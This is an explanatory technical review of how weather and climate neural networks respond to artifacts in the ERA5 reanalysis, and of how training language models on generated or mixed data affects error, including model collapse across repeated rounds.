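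The averaging is visible in real forecasts. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compared GraphCast with GenCast, a later Google DeepMind network that generates many possible forecasts instead of one. One day before Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan in October 2019, GraphCast's humidity map was blurry and looked like the average of 50 GenCast forecasts, which were each sharp. A network like GenCast should also treat a rare artifact differently. If it learned ERA5 perfectly, about 7% of its forecasts would contain the full 3 K artifact and the rest would contain none of it.

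### False warm spells over Ethiopia

The false warm spells that Christensen and colleagues found in ERA5 are a good test of the hedging argument because they are large, intermittent and well explained. A group of Ethiopian weather stations often sends no reading at 06:00 UTC (9 a.m. local time) but sends one at 09:00 UTC (around noon). ERA5's scheme for near-surface temperature accepts readings up to three hours late, so it compares the noon temperature with a forecast for the morning. Even when a 03:00 reading also exists, the scheme uses the later of two equally distant readings, so the error is always warm.

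Usually the noon reading does no harm, because the scheme rejects any reading that differs from the background by more than 7.5 °C, and the morning warming is often larger than that. On days with less warming, the scheme accepts the reading. It assumes a typical error of 1.5 K for the background and 2 K for the reading, so the gain formula gives K = 2.25/6.25 = 0.36. A single reading 7 °C above the background would warm the analysis by about 2.5 °C, and several such readings would warm it more. Only 20 to 30 readings are typically available for an area about 700 km across, so each one influences a wide region. The result is a warm patch of up to 5 K, roughly 1,000 km across and centred near Addis Ababa.

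The rejection threshold makes the artifact rarer but harder to predict. Without the threshold, the noon readings would warm the analysis every morning the stations reported late, and a network could learn most of that warming as if it were part of the local climate.

Christensen and colleagues ran GraphCast for one six-hour step from every ERA5 analysis between 2014 and 2016. They counted an event whenever the forecast, averaged over a six-by-six-degree box, was more than 1.5 K colder than ERA5. Events occurred at 06:00 UTC on 7.2% of dates, but on at most 1.5% at the other three analysis times. On the mornings with events, ECMWF's own background forecasts agreed with GraphCast, and ERA5's temperatures higher up did not jump.

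The frequency also changed over the decades, from 8.0% in 1980 to 3.6% in 1990, 0.5% in 2000 and 2.7% in 2010. If the spells were about 3 K warm throughout, the increase after 2000 would have raised the region's average morning temperature by 0.2 K, so an intermittent artifact can also create a false trend.

### How GraphCast responded

GraphCast was trained on data from 1979 to 2017, which includes the mornings that Christensen and colleagues examined. Its loss function gives near-surface temperature as much weight as an upper-air variable on all 37 levels combined. Near-surface temperature should therefore be the variable most likely to show hedging.

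On mornings without an event, GraphCast's forecasts for the region were 0.14 K too warm on average. Christensen and colleagues compared this with about 186,000 randomly placed land areas of the same size, and the bias was higher in the Ethiopian region than in 98.8% of them. But GraphCast's forecasts tend to be slightly too cold over land at that hour, which makes a warm bias stand out. A cold bias of 0.14 K would have been unremarkable, so the size of the error alone doesn't show that the artifact caused it.

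A rough calculation, which Christensen and colleagues do not make, supports hedging as the explanation. With events of about 3 K on 7% of mornings, the formula above gives a warm bias of 0.2 K. The average frequency in the five periods they sampled is only 4.4%, which gives 0.13 K. A network that hedged almost fully would be expected to show the measured bias of 0.14 K. The close match is partly luck, because the sample covers only seven of the 39 training years and GraphCast has regional biases from other causes.

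GraphCast also received the artifact as input. When a forecast started from a falsely warm analysis at 06:00, its average error at 12:00 was −0.15 K, against −0.045 K after a normal start. These forecasts were about 0.1 K colder than usual, whereas carrying forward even a tenth of the false warmth would have made them about 0.3 K warmer. GraphCast therefore removed the false warmth and slightly overcorrected. Part of the difference may come from the weather on those days, since the noon readings pass the check more often when the daily temperature range is small.

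Christensen and colleagues conclude that GraphCast largely ignored the error, and the small size of both effects supports this. They also see a hint that GraphCast can detect a surface temperature that doesn't fit the air above. This is less certain, because training to minimise squared error would produce the same behaviour even if the network had learned no physics. The false warmth appears in the 12:00 analysis on only 0.2% of dates, so a network that carried it forward would have had a larger training loss, and GraphCast learned to discount it. Separating the two explanations would require training a second GraphCast on data without the false warm spells.

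### Jumps between assimilation windows

ERA5's 12-hour assimilation windows create a more regular artifact. Because the windows end at 09:00 and 21:00 UTC, the analyses for 06:00 and 18:00 use observations from up to three hours later, and those for 00:00 and 12:00 use observations from up to nine hours later. Price and colleagues warn that this may improve the scores of forecasts started at 00:00 or 12:00, and they started their own test forecasts at 06:00 and 18:00.

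A network with a six-hour step, such as GraphCast, has to learn two kinds of transition. The states at 00:00 and 06:00 come from the same window, but the step from 06:00 to 12:00 crosses into the next one, so its target includes any jump at the boundary, such as the one in near-surface wind over tropical oceans. Because the jump occurs at the same hours every day, a network that receives the time of day can learn to forecast it. This corresponds to p close to 1 in the calculation above.

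GenCast (2023) forecasts in 12-hour steps. Each step crosses exactly one boundary, and the states at both ends include the same amount of later data. The jumps are still in the training data, but they now affect every step of a forecast instead of only some. However, GenCast gives no forecast for the hours between steps.

### Retraining on a corrected stratosphere

A network can easily discount false warmth that vanishes within six hours. ERA5's lower stratosphere, however, was too cold from 2000 to 2006, so the error was present in both the input and the target. A network that preserved the error therefore had a lower loss than one that corrected it. ECMWF later released ERA5.1 for those years, so researchers can train the same network on both versions and compare the results.

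Tao, Xie and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings*, using a generative network called FM-Cast. In winter, strong westerly winds circle the Arctic in the stratosphere. During a sudden warming, these winds collapse within days and the air over the pole warms by up to 50 °C. FM-Cast forecasts these events from daily ERA5 fields. Tao and colleagues tested it on 18 major warmings between 1998 and 2024, training three versions so that none was tested on years it had been trained on.

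They then replaced the data for 2000 to 2006 with ERA5.1 and retrained the model from scratch. The forecasts for several events changed noticeably, usually towards stronger polar winds or a later collapse. Accuracy did not improve overall, and the borderline events that had been difficult for FM-Cast remained difficult.

Tao and colleagues suggest that the correction may have introduced jumps, since the new training record switched from ERA5 to ERA5.1 and back again. ECMWF's account of the two products makes this plausible, at least high in the atmosphere. At 1 hPa, the top level that FM-Cast uses, switching to ERA5.1 for those seven years may only delay the 3 K temperature drop, so that it occurs in 2007 instead of 2000. Lower down, where ERA5.1 removes a well-documented error, the combined record should be more consistent than the original.

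Their other explanation is that FM-Cast had few examples to learn from, with only 21 to 23 major warmings in each training set, so small changes in the data or in the random starting point of training could change the forecasts. One sign of this is that forecasts changed even for the warmings of 1998 and 1999. If Tao and colleagues kept the same division of years, the version tested on those events had only two corrected winters, 2005 and 2006, among 38. Those corrections seem unlikely to have caused the changes directly. The experiment therefore shows that FM-Cast is sensitive to retraining, but not how much of the cold bias the original version had learned.

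### Climate emulators and the problem of the clock

Climate emulators are networks that simulate decades of weather instead of days. Most use each output as the next input for thousands of steps, so an error too small to matter in a six-hour forecast can build up. *AIMIP Phase 1* compares eight emulators from six groups. Each runs five simulations of the atmosphere from October 1978 to the end of 2024, with monthly sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs.

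The rules forbid using the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. It has risen so steadily that a network could use it as a clock and learn when particular events happened, such as the major El Niños. A network could also use a clock to learn ERA5's artifacts. For example, the weather did not cause the drop in ERA5's stratospheric temperature in January 2000, but a network that receives the date, or any input that tracks it, can predict the drop perfectly.

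Removing carbon dioxide from an emulator's inputs can make it underestimate warming over land. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) tested ACE2-ERA5, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained with carbon dioxide as an input. They ran it 37 times with rising carbon dioxide and 37 times with the concentration fixed, using observed sea temperatures in both sets. With the concentration fixed, the land no longer warmed, whereas in physics-based models warmer seas alone produce about two thirds of the land warming. ACE2-ERA5 had learned to link nearly all of the land warming to carbon dioxide. The AIMIP version of the emulator, which lacks the carbon dioxide input, shows very little land warming.

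Sea temperatures can also reveal the date. The wind high above the equator alternates between easterly and westerly in a cycle of a little over two years, called the quasi-biennial oscillation. The cycle arises within the atmosphere, so sea temperatures don't set its timing. Yet the output of cBottle-1.3, an emulator from NVIDIA, had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed cycle from 1980 to 2014. From 2015, after its training data ended, the correlation was −0.1.

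cBottle generates each state separately from the sea temperatures and the date, so it has no memory that could carry the cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues infer that it recognised the pattern of sea temperatures in each training month and retrieved the stratospheric wind that went with it. The cycle itself is real, so this is a failure of the network and not an inherited artifact. The same shortcut could let cBottle reproduce ERA5's dated steps, which would then disappear after 2014.

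### Trends that the emulators miss

Most emulators do not reliably reproduce ERA5's trends, true or false, as they would if they simply copied it. ERA5's land areas warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014. Baxter and colleagues found that the middle 90% of the AIMIP simulations ranged from 0.28 K of cooling to 1.18 K of warming. Physics-based models driven by observed sea temperatures had a narrower range, from 0.63 to 1.06 K of warming. NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network, followed ERA5 closely, while MD-1.5, from the University of Maryland, cooled slightly.

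A network trained on data with a warming trend may not reproduce that trend, because missing it completely barely raises the loss. A warming of 0.96 K over 34 years is less than 0.0001 K per day, and errors in forecasting the next day's weather are thousands of times larger. Emulators can still produce warming by learning how the atmosphere responds to warmer seas, but training on short steps does little to make that response accurate.

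Physics-based models are a useful control because they weren't trained on ERA5. In summer, ERA5 has a wave-like pattern of wind trends over the North Atlantic and Europe, with an average strength of 3.7 metres per second over 34 years. No simulation by an emulator or a physics-based model reached that strength. The only fault in ERA5 that could explain both shortfalls is a trend that is itself too strong. Over the central Pacific, however, physics-based models respond more strongly to the changing sea temperatures than the emulators do, so the emulators' weak response there looks like a failure of the networks.

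Humidity is the clearest case in which emulators failed to learn a suspected artifact. In ERA5, the lower atmosphere over tropical oceans became drier until the 1990s and then moister again. Other reanalyses differ, and the early drying may come from the assimilation. Most emulators produced almost no trend or a weak moistening, although their training data included the drying. They also missed much of the real change in regional winds, so they may have missed the drying for the same reason, rather than because they detected an error.

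### Cooling without its cause

In most of the AIMIP emulators, the lower stratosphere cools over the satellite era, as it does in ERA5. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss cause this cooling, but the emulators receive neither as input. They do receive sea temperatures, which rose over the same period. A network can therefore learn to predict the correct cooling trend from warming seas, even though they did not cause it. *AIMIP Phase 1* anticipates this problem. The error can become visible when sea temperatures and the physical causes stop changing together, for instance if ozone recovers while the seas continue to warm.

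Some of the cooling may also come from errors in ERA5. If ERA5 were 0.5 K too cold from 2000 to 2006 and had no other error, a straight line fitted to 1981–2014 would show 0.2 K of false cooling, because those years fall in the later half of the period. Emulators trained on ERA5 without the ERA5.1 correction could learn part of that cooling through the sea temperatures. Comparing the emulators with balloon temperatures, or retraining one on a corrected record, would show how much of the cooling is real.

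### Sudden jumps in ArchesWeather

ArchesWeather began as a forecasting network, and ArchesWeatherGen is its generative counterpart. Baxter and colleagues report large, sudden jumps in the land temperatures that both simulate. The jumps begin in the stratosphere and occur between 1981 and 1994. They account for part of the apparent warming, and allowing for them lowers the ratio of land to ocean warming by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen.

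Sudden steps in the simulations that start in the stratosphere resemble ERA5's known faults, but Baxter and colleagues describe the steps' timing as random and do not link them to ERA5. The timing argues against a direct link, because all simulations of a model receive the same sea temperatures, so a step learned from a particular date in ERA5 should appear in the same year in each simulation. ERA5's best-known stratospheric step also came in 2000, after the last of the simulated steps.

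The emulator's own dynamics are a more likely cause. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (Singh, Brunstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the 45-year simulations as stable, though Baxter and colleagues may have analysed a later version. But a variant that received no sea temperatures drifted for a long time before settling into a strongly biased climate. Singh and colleagues also found that averaging four networks at every step reduced the bias, probably because a single network's errors accumulate quickly. A jump within the first sixteen years could be a similar shift from the starting state to the emulator's own climate.

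ERA5 could still be an indirect cause of the jumps. Its stratosphere has different average temperatures in different periods, and an emulator trained on all of them might learn several stable states and switch between them at random. Neither paper tests this. If the jumps persisted after training on a record without these temperature shifts, ERA5 would not be the cause.

### Sea temperature over land

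The modelling groups add another kind of filled value to the emulators' inputs. Sea temperature doesn't exist over land, but most networks need a number in every cell of the map. These fills have no true value to be compared with, so they have no fill error c in the usual sense. They can still affect what the network learns, and the effect shows particularly when the sea becomes warmer than it ever was in training.

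*AIMIP Phase 1* tests this by raising all sea temperatures by 2 K and by 4 K. In physics-based models, the land then warms more than the sea, but the emulators' responses differ widely.

| Emulator | Value used over land | Value raised with the sea? | Response of the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | None needed | – | Warms more than the sea |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | None needed | – | Cools |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the sea to the east and west | Yes | Warms more than the sea |
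| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Constant average | No | Warms, but not more than the sea |
| cBottle-1.3 | Constant 290 K | No | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Constant average, with a map of valid cells | No | Cools |

None of the emulators that use a constant fill value produces the extra land warming. This may be because the constant stays the same while the sea around it warms, which creates a contrast at the coast that never occurred in training. But ACE2.1-ERA5 needs no fill and also cools over land. *AIMIP Phase 1* therefore concludes that the filling method doesn't necessarily explain the differences, and that network design must matter too.

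To keep their network from learning the fill, Singh and colleagues in the ArchesWeather group left land cells out of the loss for sea temperature, so training did not push the network to reproduce the constant there. During a simulation, they also reset those cells after each step to keep the network's own values over land out of the next input. Of the designs they compared, the final version reproduced ERA5's average climate best, although results varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random start.

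These precautions don't help with unfamiliar sea temperatures. Singh and colleagues attribute the network's weak response to seas warmed by 2 K and 4 K partly to training with squared error. When the input lies outside the training data, the network still tends towards the average of the states it learned from, which come from a cooler climate. In their latitude profiles, the response to 4 K of warming is close to the response to 2 K. They suggest forecasting the change from one day to the next instead of the full state, so that the pull towards the average affects only the change, but their earlier attempts at this produced unstable simulations. The filled land values may add to the problem. Training one of these emulators twice, with only those values changed, would show by how much.

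## One round of training on real and generated samples mixed together

Weather networks learn from infill because nobody measured the missing values. Developers of language models often add model output to real training data because generating a million more examples costs less than collecting them. Averaging over more data reduces the random error in what the new model learns, but the generated examples also add a systematic error that more examples from the same generator cannot remove.

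### Estimating an average

This trade-off already appears in estimating an average. Suppose that real values scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 1. A generator supplies further values, independent of the real ones, with the same scatter but too high by c = 0.1. With n real values and m generated ones, the filled fraction is f = m/(n + m), and the pooled average is too high by f·c, as in the first section. Its expected squared error is

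1/(n + m) + f²c².

The first term is the variance, which every additional value reduces. The second is the squared bias, which approaches c² = 0.01 as the share of generated values approaches 1.

| Real values | Generated values | Squared error, real data alone | All values pooled | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
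| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00255 | 0.000099 |

Adding the same 10,000 generated values to 100 real ones does no harm, but adding them to 10,000 real ones makes the squared error 25 times larger. Pooling gives a smaller error than the real data alone only if the generated share f is below 1/(nc²), which here is 100/n. With up to 100 real values, any amount of generated data helps. With 10,000 real values, the generated share has to stay below 1%, and with a million, below 0.01%.

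The best weighting treats the two averages like two instruments of different quality. The generated average gets the weight

(1/n) / (1/n + 1/m + c²).

This is the gain formula from data assimilation, with the squared bias counted as part of the generated values' error. It gives the generated values a weight of about 50% when there are 100 real and 10,000 generated values, and about 1% when there are 10,000 of each. Even with this weighting, an unlimited supply of generated values helps only as much as 1/c² = 100 additional real ones, which would double a sample of 100 but add only 1% to a sample of 10,000.

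To choose the best weight, researchers need to know c. With only 100 real values, an estimate of c from comparing the two averages is typically off by 0.1, which is as large as c itself. The best weight is therefore hardest to find in small studies, where generated data could help most, but pairing real and generated values for the same cases can give a better estimate of c.

### Four sources of error in regression

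*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) extends this reasoning to a model that learns step by step. In linear regression, a model predicts a label as a weighted sum of its inputs. The real and generated examples have the same kinds of inputs, but their labels follow two different sets of weights, as happens when a flawed older model labels real inputs. The new model goes through the shuffled examples once and adjusts its weights slightly after each. This procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is also the basis of neural network training.

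Let c² now stand for the average squared difference between the predictions of the two sets of weights. Li and Zou prove that, up to constant factors, the model's extra error on real data is at most the sum of four terms.

| Term | Cause | As the data grow with f fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Training has not fully corrected the starting weights | Vanishes |
| Variance | The labels contain noise | Vanishes |
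| Fluctuation | Real and generated examples pull the weights in different directions, in proportion to f·c² | Vanishes |
| Drift | On average, the pull is partly towards the generator's weights | Approaches f²c² |

The first three terms vanish only if the number of input patterns the model must learn grows more slowly than the number of examples. A matching lower bound shows that the drift is unavoidable. The share f appears squared because the weights that best fit the mixture lie a fraction f of the way from the real weights to the generator's. This puts the predictions off by f times the mismatch, and squaring this error gives f²c². In a simulation with 5,000 inputs and 50,000 examples, Li and Zou found that the error rose almost in proportion to f².

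The drift disappears if the model trains on the generated examples first and on the real ones afterwards. The generated examples then determine only where the second stage starts, and enough real data can correct a bad start. For a model with one weight, Li and Zou show that the first stage helps exactly when

c² + σ²/m < (starting error)²,

where σ² is the noise variance of the generated labels. With c = 0.1, σ = 1 and a starting error of 0.2, at least 34 generated examples are needed. If the starting error is below 0.1, no number of them helps.

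### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, had already proved that the error has a floor proportional to f²c², for models fitted to all the data at once. They assume that inputs follow a normal distribution, that real and generated labels follow different linear rules, and that both the generated share and the mismatch stay fixed as the data set grows. In the simplest case, with d inputs, n examples in total and label noise of variance σ², the test error is roughly

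σ²d/n + f²c².

Adding data reduces only the first term, so the error levels off. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse. The word "collapse" is misleading, because the model only stops improving with more data and doesn't get worse. This happens after a single round of training, without the feedback loop usually associated with the term.

Their most quoted claim is that as little as one generated example in 1,000 can cause collapse. At f = 0.001 the floor is a millionth of c². If the mismatch is as large as the label noise (c² = σ²), the first term reaches that level only at a million examples per input. Until then the error keeps falling almost as if all the data were real. At f = 0.5 the floor is c²/4, and the first term reaches it at four examples per input. The claim is therefore correct in the limit of unlimited data, but it does not mean that 0.1% of generated text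 noticeably damages a model of practical size. The floor also approaches zero if the generator improves enough for c to do so.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on a mix of "real" and generated children's stories, all written in simple language. A larger language model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote the "real" stories, and another GPT-2 of the same size wrote the generated ones. The generated share ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Moderate shares slowed the improvement that normally comes with more training text. The researchers expected improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment did not establish that it does.

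The effect of model size depends on how much data there is. In the theory, a larger model suffers more from a serious mismatch when examples outnumber parameters, because it can learn the generator's errors in more detail. Once parameters outnumber examples, larger models can become more robust, though the mismatch still affects them. Li and Zou similarly find that the drift grows with model size and then levels off. Results from GPT-2 models of 12, 18 and 24 layers, trained only on generated stories, are consistent with this. The larger models did better with less than about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, and the smaller ones did better beyond about 30 billion.

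### Replacing human text with generated textbooks and stories

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, tested mixtures in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. In each run, they trained GPT-2 from scratch on 50 billion tokens, varying the share that was generated. The human text came from Dolma, a large open collection, and the generated text from Cosmopedia, which Mixtral-8x7B wrote from prompts. They measured perplexity on 22 kinds of text, such as patents, medical abstracts and film subtitles. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

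| Generated share | Average perplexity on 22 kinds of text | Average score on seven question-answering and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.4 | 41.7 |
| 25% | 22.3 | 40.7 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 41.6 |
| 75% | 27.0 | 41.2 |
| 100% | 49.3 | 40.3 |

Perplexity rises with each increase in the share of generated text, but the test scores hardly change. The model trained on 50% generated text scored almost the same as the one trained on human text alone, although Zhu and colleagues describe the scores as declining. Models this small may be too weak for the tests to distinguish them.

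Intermediate shares of generated text do less damage than the f² rule predicts. The increase in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) at a 50% share is about 13% of the increase at 100%, while the rule predicts 25%. The comparison is rough because the theory concerns squared error in a linear model. One possible reason for the gap is that a linear model has to average the two sources, while a language model can recognise generated text by its style and predict each kind differently.

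A lack of variety explains part of the harm. When Zhu and colleagues scored both collections with Llama-3-8B, a larger language model, the perplexity of human passages ranged from about 1 to more than 100, but that of generated passages stayed mostly below 14. Cosmopedia therefore contained few of the unusual passages found in human writing. Selecting the generated passages most similar to human text did not solve the problem, probably because selection can't supply passages the generator never wrote.

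Zhu and colleagues propose token-level editing instead. Llama-3-8B estimates the probability of each token in human text given the words before it. Where that probability is at least 99%, the method draws a new token from the model's eight most likely choices, and it leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Pretraining a model with a billion parameters on the edited text raised its average score on eight tests from 32.75 to 33.11. Editing gave a larger gain in further training on medical text, from 38.83 to 40.89.

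It is hard to see why the edits would help this much. The procedure leaves a token with a probability of 99% unchanged at least 99 times in 100. In the medical text, only 27% of tokens had a probability above 90%, so fewer than three tokens in 1,000 should have changed. The pretraining gain is also small compared with the uncertainty of about one point on individual tests in a related experiment by the same group. The results show that such light editing is harmless, but they are weak evidence that it improves a model.

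### Training a model on its own answers

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, studied fine-tuning, in which an already trained model is trained further on a specific task. They used open models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. A model fine-tuned on real examples generated new ones, which replaced up to half of the real examples in the next round of fine-tuning. They deliberately did not check or filter the generated examples.

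For the version with 6.9 billion parameters, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 24.1% without generated examples to 22.8% when they made up 20% of the mix, 19.3% at 30% and 14.2% at 50%. Scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a given passage, fell less, from 68.2 to 60.3 at 50%. Du and colleagues conclude that up to 20% is safe and that larger models tolerate more. But elsewhere in the paper they give the same model's mathematics accuracy at 30% as 23.8%, which would mean almost no loss, so the threshold is too uncertain to use as a rule.

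A decline is still plausible in this design. A model that solves a quarter of test problems probably writes many wrong solutions, and without a check those solutions become training targets. The model also learns nothing from its own answers that it didn't already get from the real examples.

### Rephrased web text

Experiments with rephrased text have had better results. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text was unfiltered data from CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages. Mistral-7B generated the synthetic text by rewriting these pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, or by writing new textbook chapters on topics taken from them.

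At large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds real text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on real text alone. Rephrased text alone had no advantage over real text, and generated textbooks alone were clearly worse. Models trained on one third generated textbooks overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks did not. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

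Kang and colleagues argue that these results contradict the claim that any generated data must eventually do harm. The results do show that the claim doesn't hold for all practical training, but they don't refute the theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues, which assumes that the test data come from the same source as the real training data. Kang and colleagues trained on raw web pages and tested on other material, such as Wikipedia, so their real data didn't match the test data either. In the averaging example, if the real values were too low by 0.05 and the generated ones too high by 0.1, the two errors would cancel when one third of the data was generated. A similar cancellation may explain why mixtures did better than either source alone, but simple word counts don't support this, because raw CommonCrawl was closest to the test texts in its word frequencies.

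Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, avoided this complication by testing on the same kind of web text they trained on. They trained a model with 300 million parameters and had only 200 million tokens of real text, from 164,000 documents. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, and tuned how many times to repeat the real text and how much generated text to mix in.

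The loss on real web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41. A model trained without rephrasing would have needed an estimated 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss. By that estimate, about 3.7 billion generated tokens were as useful as 96 million real ones. The benefit levelled off near 32 versions per document, much as in the averaging example, where unlimited generated data are worth only a fixed number of real values. But the limit also depends on how researchers use the generated text. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the factor from 1.48 to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original document raised it to 1.80.

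### Why the results differ

Where generated text gets its content matters a great deal. Kang and colleagues used the same generator for rephrased pages and textbooks, so a difference in generators can't explain why the textbooks did worse. A rephrased page keeps most of its content from a real document, much as conditional infill follows nearby observations. A textbook chapter written from a few keywords is closer to an unconditional sample, because its content comes mostly from the generator. Cosmopedia, which did so badly in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, is also text of this second kind.

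In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on different collections and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Cosmopedia scored 10.3, compared with 11.8 for web pages selected for educational value and 13.8 for DCLM, the best collection of web text they tested. A generated collection based on rephrased pages scored 13.5. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested a weak generated collection, so their result does not apply to generated text in general.

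The generator's knowledge relative to the new model's also matters. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on vastly more text than the 200 million tokens available to Kim and colleagues' model, so its rewritten pages could add information missing from those tokens. Kim and colleagues argue that this is not the only reason for the gain, but they did not test this by training a generator on the same small data set. The GPT-2 and Pythia generators had no such advantage in knowledge over the models trained on their output. A larger generator is not always better. Kang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 produced better training text than the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version brought no further gain. For most prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tried, a one-billion-parameter generator was enough.

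The rephrasing experiments succeeded with little filtering, and strict consistency in the generated text can even do harm. Niklaus and colleagues had two models turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions. Qwen 3 followed the requested format every time in a sample of 1,000, while SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions in only 68% of cases. But SmolLM2's output produced better models, apparently because it was more varied. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 texts from Qwen 3 began with the same word. Checking that answers are correct, rather than just well formatted, is probably more important when a model trains on its own answers.

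The value of generated text also depends on what it replaces. Zhu and colleagues replaced new human text with generated text, so the generated text had to be better than human text to help. Kim and colleagues had no more real text to add, so their alternative was to repeat what they had. Similarly, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that at a trillion tokens, the best generated share was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. The paper attributes the benefit of generated text to the diminishing returns from repeating real text. But 25% was the largest share tested for the bigger model, so its best share may be higher. Kang and colleagues saw the opposite trend with model size, as larger models did slightly better with one third rephrased text than with two thirds. They had a large supply of web text, so a substitute may have been less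 useful.

The best share of generated text depends on the test. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest average scores with 60% to 80% generated text, twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend based on loss. Much of the gain came from tests that resemble the generated formats. Rewriting pages as tables with a question and answer raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking text that merely looks more like the test for better training text. Mixing in real web text reversed much of the drop in everyday reasoning. Across all tests, tutorials alone gave an average score of 12.3, while an equal mixture of tutorials and real text gave 14.3.

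## Repeated rounds of training on generated samples

When a model trains once on a mixture of real and generated examples, the generator's bias limits how low the model's error can go. If that model then generates training data for the next one, each round adds new errors, which the next model learns as if they were facts about the world. Whether these errors grow without limit depends mostly on what happens to the real data between rounds.

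### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest loop of this kind starts from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ². Each round consists of drawing n values from the current curve and fitting a new bell curve to them, which is then used for the next round. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve under which the drawn values are most probable. The new curve's mean is the average of the values, and its variance is their average squared distance from that average.

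This variance is slightly too small, because the average of a sample lies closer to the sample's own values than the true mean does. On average the fit keeps a share 1 − 1/n of the variance, and the loss repeats in every round. After t rounds,

expected variance = σ² (1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 100, 99% of the variance is left after one round and 37% after 100 rounds.

The mean wanders at the same time. In each round it moves by a random step whose variance is the current variance divided by n, and nothing pulls it back. Adding up the steps gives

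expected squared displacement of the mean = σ² [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t].

The two expressions always add up to σ², so as the samples become less varied, the error in the mean grows. After 100 rounds with n = 100, the mean is typically off by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Eventually the model produces only a single value, which could be almost anything the original distribution produced.

The average of 37% also understates how much variance a typical run loses. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance is left. The changes in variance multiply from round to round, so a few runs that keep much more of it pull up the average. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that this makes averages over many runs a poor guide, since a developer of large models trains only one sequence of them.

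Statisticians often correct the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still collapses to zero with probability one. The average across runs stays at σ² only because a shrinking share of runs has an increasingly large variance.

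### Why rare cases disappear first

Narrowing a bell curve affects extreme values far more than ordinary ones. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean become about three times rarer, and values more than three away become almost 4,000 times rarer.

A sample can also entirely miss rare items, such as unusual words or facts. If an item makes up a share q of the original distribution, the chance that n samples contain no copy of it is (1 − q)^n, or roughly e^(−nq). A model that learns by counting gives a missing item a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. In large data sets, the chance that an item has disappeared depends almost entirely on the expected number of copies in the first data set.

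| Expected copies in the first data set | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 10 rounds | Lost after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | 14% |

A rare item's average share over many runs stays the same, because the item becomes more common in the few runs where it survives. Shumailov and colleagues show that the loop eventually leaves only one item, and that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share. They call the loss of rare cases "early model collapse" and the convergence to a distribution that barely resembles the original "late model collapse".

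Neural networks can produce sentences that were never in their training data, so they may keep some items that a counting model would lose. They can also lose items faster than a counting model, because developers often generate text with settings that favour probable words. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a detector for generated text in training data, reports that earlier theory found the rare end of the distribution is cut off rather than thinned out evenly.

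### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered its perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations became the training set for the next model, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times.

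When no original text was kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly in a second version, where each round included a random 10% of the original text and the model was trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

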